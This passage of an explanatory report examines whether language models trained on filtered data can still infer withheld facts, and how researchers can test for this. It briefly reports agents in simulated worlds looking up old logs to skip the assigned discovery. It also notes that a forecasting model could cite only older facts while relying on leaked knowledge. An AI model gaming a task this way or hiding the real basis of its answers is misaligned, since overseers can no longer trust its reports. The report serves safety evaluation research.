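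Zahavy's point about prediction errors is also mainly about training. While answering a question, a model can notice that two theories conflict even if both predict the available data well. Zahavy says that a conflict of this kind, between Newton's instantaneous gravity and the new theories of electromagnetic fields, motivated Einstein. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could find such a contradiction, much as it finds a bug in a program, but doubts that it could choose the right new premises to resolve it.

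He also thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915. Zahavy treats the idea that acceleration mimics gravity as the crucial leap, but that idea was already in print by 1911. A model could therefore conceivably pass Hassabis's test without making the leap Zahavy considers impossible, although it would still have to find some of Einstein's later assumptions.

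The 2026 results don't refute Zahavy's claim about physics. The Riemann hypothesis and the 3SUM hypothesis were already written down as precise statements, and a proof of either starts from accepted axioms. Zahavy had predicted that models would do well at such work. The physics problems also had known premises.

But Zahavy writes that the need for a leap is universal, even if it takes a different form in mathematics. A long proof usually needs intermediate ideas that neither the axioms nor the conjecture suggest. The 2026 results in mathematics are evidence against his view. In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan, who is sceptical about AI's grasp of physical laws, called this real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced new, small-scale abstractions and had not simply searched by brute force. He added that it still combined ideas from the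 existing literature, and he did not consider it a leap like Einstein's.

This dispute may matter less for filtering than it seems to. Most of the knowledge that developers want to withhold applies accepted principles to a particular purpose and doesn't require a new theory of nature. The filter leaves in the textbooks that teach those principles, so a model that could combine existing ideas but never make Einstein's kind of leap might still reconstruct that knowledge.

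### When thinking can't check the answer

A mathematician can check a proof without doing an experiment, and a computer can check one with millions of lines. Physics has no equivalent way to confirm a theory. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute, a centre for theoretical physics in Canada, told Chang that theories have to be tested against nature, because an entirely consistent theory can still be wrong.

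The observations that would decide between theories may be slow or impossible to get. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* contrasts mathematics, where "experiments" are digital, fast and cheap, with laboratory work, where people have to mix reagents, grow cells, wait for reactions and deal with noisy data. Smidt (2026) points out that the instruments people can build limit which questions they can ask. Some instruments are very large, such as neutrino detectors that hold thousands of tons of liquid argon.

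Suppose the withheld fact is the only working combination of five settings for a process, each with ten possible values, and a failed test reveals nothing about which settings were wrong. The table shows how long it would take to try every remaining combination, depending on how many values a model can rule out beforehand.

| Possible values left per setting | Combinations | At one second per test | At one day per test |
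|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 28 hours | 274 years |
| 3 | 243 | 4 minutes | 8 months |
| 2 | 32 | 32 seconds | 1 month |

Leaving the settings out of the data offers almost no protection when each test takes a second, as it might for a computer program, even if the model knows nothing about them. It offers a great deal of protection when each test takes a day in a laboratory, but that protection shrinks quickly once the model can make good guesses. For example, narrowing each setting from ten possible values to three cuts the number of tests by a factor of about 400.

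Real experiments can be easier or harder than this. A failed attempt often gives a clue to what went wrong, which shortens the search. But materials may be expensive or hard to obtain, and an attempt with the right settings can still fail because someone carried it out badly. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and rarely write it down. A filter does little to withhold such skill, since most of it was never in the training data. For the same reason, a model that has recovered all the written facts may still be unable to give a beginner everything they need.

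AI systems that can run their own experiments get around part of this limit. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tests AI agents in simulated worlds whose hidden rules they have to discover by experimenting. In early runs, some agents with access to old logs tried to look up previous attempts instead of working out the rules themselves. An accurate simulator could also let a filtered model replace some of the missing laboratory results with simulated ones. Without one, someone still has to do the physical experiments.

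## How to test whether a withheld fact can be inferred

When a filtered model gives the right answer about a withheld fact, it may have inferred the answer, read it in a document the filter missed, or guessed. The answer looks the same in all three cases, so researchers have to compare several scores to tell the cases apart. Various groups have carried out parts of the test described here.

### Two models and three kinds of fact

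The test needs a model trained on filtered data and an unfiltered twin with the same design and training compute. Because models fail to learn much of their training data, the twin's score indicates how well the filtered model would have done without the filter. Pretraining two models is expensive, but O'Brien and colleagues have published theirs, including copies saved after 500 billion tokens, before the last stage of pretraining. Other researchers can test these models on facts that the filter removed.

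The researchers then choose harmless facts, some arbitrary and some derivable from other facts, and remove every statement of them that they can find. The arbitrary facts might be serial numbers or the names of laboratory animals. If the model can state these, the filter must have missed a copy. Each derivable fact should have a known derivation, so that the researchers can check that its premises are still in the data. If a premise is missing, a wrong answer is little evidence about the model's ability to infer. To test a date cutoff, they would also ask about predictable facts, such as population figures, and score the probabilities the model gives.

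The arbitrary and derivable facts should ideally come from the same documents, so that if the filter misses a document, the model is trained on both. For example, an article that explains a principle may also give the catalogue number of a sample. Both kinds of fact should also appear about equally often in the unfiltered data, because models recall frequent facts more reliably.

### Searching for missed statements

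Deleting a passage's exact wording from the training data does not reliably stop a model from reproducing it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still finish about 40% of the passages. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%.

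Some of the passages that the new models could finish had leaked through near-duplicates elsewhere in the data. Others followed a simple pattern, such as counting, so a model could continue them without having read them. Liu and colleagues told the two apart by examining the passages and the remaining data.

A fact can also remain in the training data in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public, for restatements of test questions. They converted each text into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, then had a language model judge the closest matches. Every problem in a set of basic programming exercises had at least one restatement. No single standard method for removing test questions from training data would have caught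 more than 6.5% of the restatements they found.

Their own search also makes mistakes. In a sample of 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge recognised at least 96% of the equivalent pairs, but it missed 30% of the pairs of competition problems in which one problem was part of the other. They also searched only 1% of the pretraining data, which is enough to estimate how common restatements are. But if the full data contained three missed statements of a fact, a 1% sample would have a 3% chance of including any of them, so researchers would have to search all the data to test for inference.

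A filtered model might also improve on derivable questions by reading similar questions about other facts. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in a reasoning test, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. The search should therefore cover questions similar to the test questions as well as statements of the answers.

### An invented example

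The results in this example are invented. Researchers ask both models 400 four-option multiple-choice questions, 200 about arbitrary facts and 200 about derivable ones, and require immediate answers. They then ask the filtered model the questions about derivable facts again and let it write out its reasoning.

| Questions | Twin | Filtered model | Share of the twin's chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
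| Arbitrary | 80% | 26% | 1 ÷ 55 = 2% |
| Derivable | 80% | 44% | 19 ÷ 55 = 35% |
| Derivable, filtered model reasons in writing | 80% | 60% | 35 ÷ 55 = 64% |

The last column counts from the 25% that a model would get by guessing, so the twin's 80% is worth 55 points.

A guessing model won't score exactly 25% every time. The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is

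√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 points. The filtered model's 26% on arbitrary facts is therefore what we would expect from guessing. Its 44% on derivable facts is about six standard errors above guessing, which is far too much for luck.

Leakage doesn't explain the result well either. If the filter had missed many documents, the model would have learned arbitrary facts from them too. Chance variation could hide a small leak, since the model's true score on arbitrary facts might be as high as 32%, or 7 points above guessing. But a leak of the same size among the derivable facts would explain only 7 of the 19 points on those facts. The rest probably comes from inference. The rise to 60% supports this, because writing out the steps helps a model derive a principle much more than it helps it recall a serial number.

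This argument assumes that the filter misses both kinds of fact equally often, which may be wrong. A serial number is easy to search for, whereas a principle might appear as an equation, in a worked exercise or in a passing remark. A more direct check is to train a third model on data that also lacks a premise needed for each known derivation. If the score on derivable facts then falls towards 25%, the earlier model was probably inferring them, because any statements of them that the filter missed would still be in the data. However, another pretraining run is expensive, and the model might use a derivation the researchers didn't think of.

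The researchers should also let the filtered model reason about the arbitrary facts. If its score on them stays near 25%, written reasoning isn't just helping it recall half-remembered statements. They should let the twin reason too. If that raised the twin's score on derivable facts to 90%, the filtered model's share would be 35 ÷ 65, or 54%, instead of 64%.

A model that knew enough general science to rule out one or two options per question could score 44% by guessing among the rest, without being sure of any answer. So the score doesn't mean that the model inferred 44% of the facts, or even 35%. Asking the questions again without options would show how often the model can produce the fact itself.

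### Unlearning a result and asking for it again

Few research groups can afford to pretrain a new model for each set of facts. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, August 2025) proposed a cheaper test. Researchers would make an existing model unlearn a scientific result, then see whether it could derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools. They would check its answer with a proof checker or a hidden set of software tests.

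According to Yang, the model would have to unlearn the result itself, paraphrases of it, supporting lemmas (smaller results used in a proof) and chains of reasoning that lead to it. But if researchers removed everything that implies the result, the model would have nothing left to derive it from. Yang therefore leaves the permitted axioms and tools in place, so the difficulty of the test depends heavily on which ones the researchers permit.

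Yang ran no experiments, but Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried the idea in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, using 20 well-known algorithms and models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. After unlearning, and without hints, the models failed every attempt at nearly half of the algorithms. One model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, succeeded in 81% of attempts before unlearning and 30% afterwards.

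The cause of the drop is unclear because the researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for not revealing the algorithm. For Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network, a model got no reward if it correctly explained the core idea, even as a fresh derivation. The models may therefore have learned to avoid the algorithms even when they could have worked them out.

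Zhao and colleagues also stopped ordinary models from writing the names of algorithms, without changing their weights. This lowered the success rate by an average of 23 percentage points across four models. On an algorithm for finding the lowest-weight cut that splits a network in two, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate fell from 70% to zero. The model had lost none of its knowledge, so a low score after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

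A model that seems to rediscover a result after unlearning may instead remember it. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) made models unlearn claims from scientific papers using one set of questions, then tested them with other questions about the same claims. In one case, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 94% to 58% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 89% to 88% on the others.

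Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model made to unlearn knowledge may not be equivalent to one retrained without it, and they suggest retraining for future research. This possible difference is the main weakness of Yang's test for a developer who wants to know whether filtering works.

### Disguising a known discovery

Another approach disguises the question instead of changing the model. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) had language models reduce 1,214 abstracts of machine-learning papers to problem statements without the solutions, then asked models to solve them without searching the web. A short description of the project by Mishra and colleagues applies the same idea to landmark discoveries, rewording them as puzzles without the usual terminology.

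Landmark discoveries are a flawed test of inference because their solutions are in the training data. A model might recognise general relativity from a description that never mentions gravity or Einstein, but it would be recalling the theory rather than inferring it. The machine-learning papers were a better test because they came from a 2025 conference whose submission deadline fell after the models' knowledge cutoffs. However, Mishra and colleagues concede that some of the papers may have been public earlier.

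The results also depended on what counted as rediscovery. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved more than 70% of the problems, as judged by another language model. Under a strict standard, GPT-OSS-120B found the same solution as the paper at most 19% of the time. Under the looser standard in an earlier version of the study, it did so 75% to 84% of the time.

For dangerous knowledge, even the looser standard may be too strict. Someone looking for a harmful method doesn't need the withheld one if another works. A test of filtering should therefore check whether the model's answer works, as a proof checker can check a proof. Mishra and colleagues didn't implement any of the solutions in their test, so they can't say how many would work in practice.

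### Dating every claim in a forecast

A forecaster often explains a prediction, and researchers can check whether each part of the explanation was available at the time. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* turns this into a procedure. It splits the explanation into single claims and defines a date for each claim c:

τ(c) = the earliest time at which c was public knowledge or derivable from it

A claim c has leaked if τ(c), the earliest date on which it was available or derivable, is later than the date from which the model is supposed to forecast. An estimate of next year's population that the model works out from earlier figures is therefore not a leak.

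Some claims affect a forecast more than others. The method therefore repeats the forecast with different subsets of the claims and calculates the average effect of adding each one, known as its Shapley value, φ. Then

leaked share = sum of |φ| for leaked claims ÷ sum of |φ| for all claims

If one leaked claim has a value of 0.3 and two clean claims have values of 0.1 each, the leaked share of the total value is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%, although only a third of the claims leaked.

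The researchers checked the method on 827 questions that were still open when the models' training data ended. Without a search tool, the models couldn't have known the outcomes, and the leaked share was at most 0.6%. On older questions, whose outcomes the models might have read, the leaked share was 1.0% to 5.2% when the models were only told to ignore later events.

In a harder test, Qwen3.5-35B had to rank companies by their share returns over the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, using only information from before December 2019. It scored 0.70, with a leaked share of 26%. A random ranking averages 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. When the researchers made the model discard leaked claims and search for earlier evidence, its score dropped to 0.61, so some of its original score had come from knowing about the pandemic. On US Supreme Court decisions, its score stayed at 0.82 after the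 same treatment, apparently because it could infer the outcomes from earlier rulings and arguments.

The method's main weakness is that it examines only the model's output. A model that has learned an outcome could base its answer on it but cite only older facts in support, and every claim would pass. The method also blocks leaked claims without removing the later knowledge from the model's weights.

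The method can also mistake inference for leakage, because in practice it dates many claims by when someone published them. If a model correctly infers something in a forecast dated 2019 that nobody wrote down until 2020, the method could count the claim as leaked. Researchers interested in withheld facts most need to recognise this kind of claim.

### Why failure is weak evidence

A model that passes a careful test can infer the fact, but one that fails may still be able to infer it when someone asks in a better way. In an early experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking never recovered an algorithm for finding the majority item in a list. A hint about the general approach raised its success rate to 88%. Someone who knows a little about a subject could easily supply such a hint.

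More computing can also help. The same model could not carry out Strassen's method for fast matrix multiplication, even with a step-by-step explanation. After practising on the problem through reinforcement learning, it succeeded on five of eight versions. This shows that a model that fails repeatedly can succeed later, but it isn't evidence of inference, because the explanation contained most of the answer.

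In the later experiment with 20 algorithms, feedback on failed attempts had a smaller effect. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded 21% of the time without feedback, 30% with its own feedback and 37% with feedback from a stronger model, but the number of algorithms it could recover stayed at ten.

Repeated failures also put only a loose limit on the chance of success. If a model fails n independent attempts, its success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues made 128 attempts per algorithm with each level of hint, so even a model that failed every time might have a success rate of 2.3%. That rate would produce about 23 correct answers in a thousand attempts, which is a serious risk if the user can easily check answers.

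A model's failure to infer a withheld fact is more informative if researchers allow long written reasoning, many attempts and some hints. They can also include positive controls, which are harmless facts that they have also removed from the training text and that take a similar number of steps to derive. If the model infers most of the controls but none of the dangerous facts, the remaining text probably lacks something needed to derive the dangerous ones. If it infers no facts of either kind, the result mostly shows that the model is weak or that the questions were badly asked.

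The developer can't easily check in advance whether a stronger model could infer the withheld facts, because existing stronger models have probably been trained on them. Someone has to train a stronger model on the filtered text and repeat the test.
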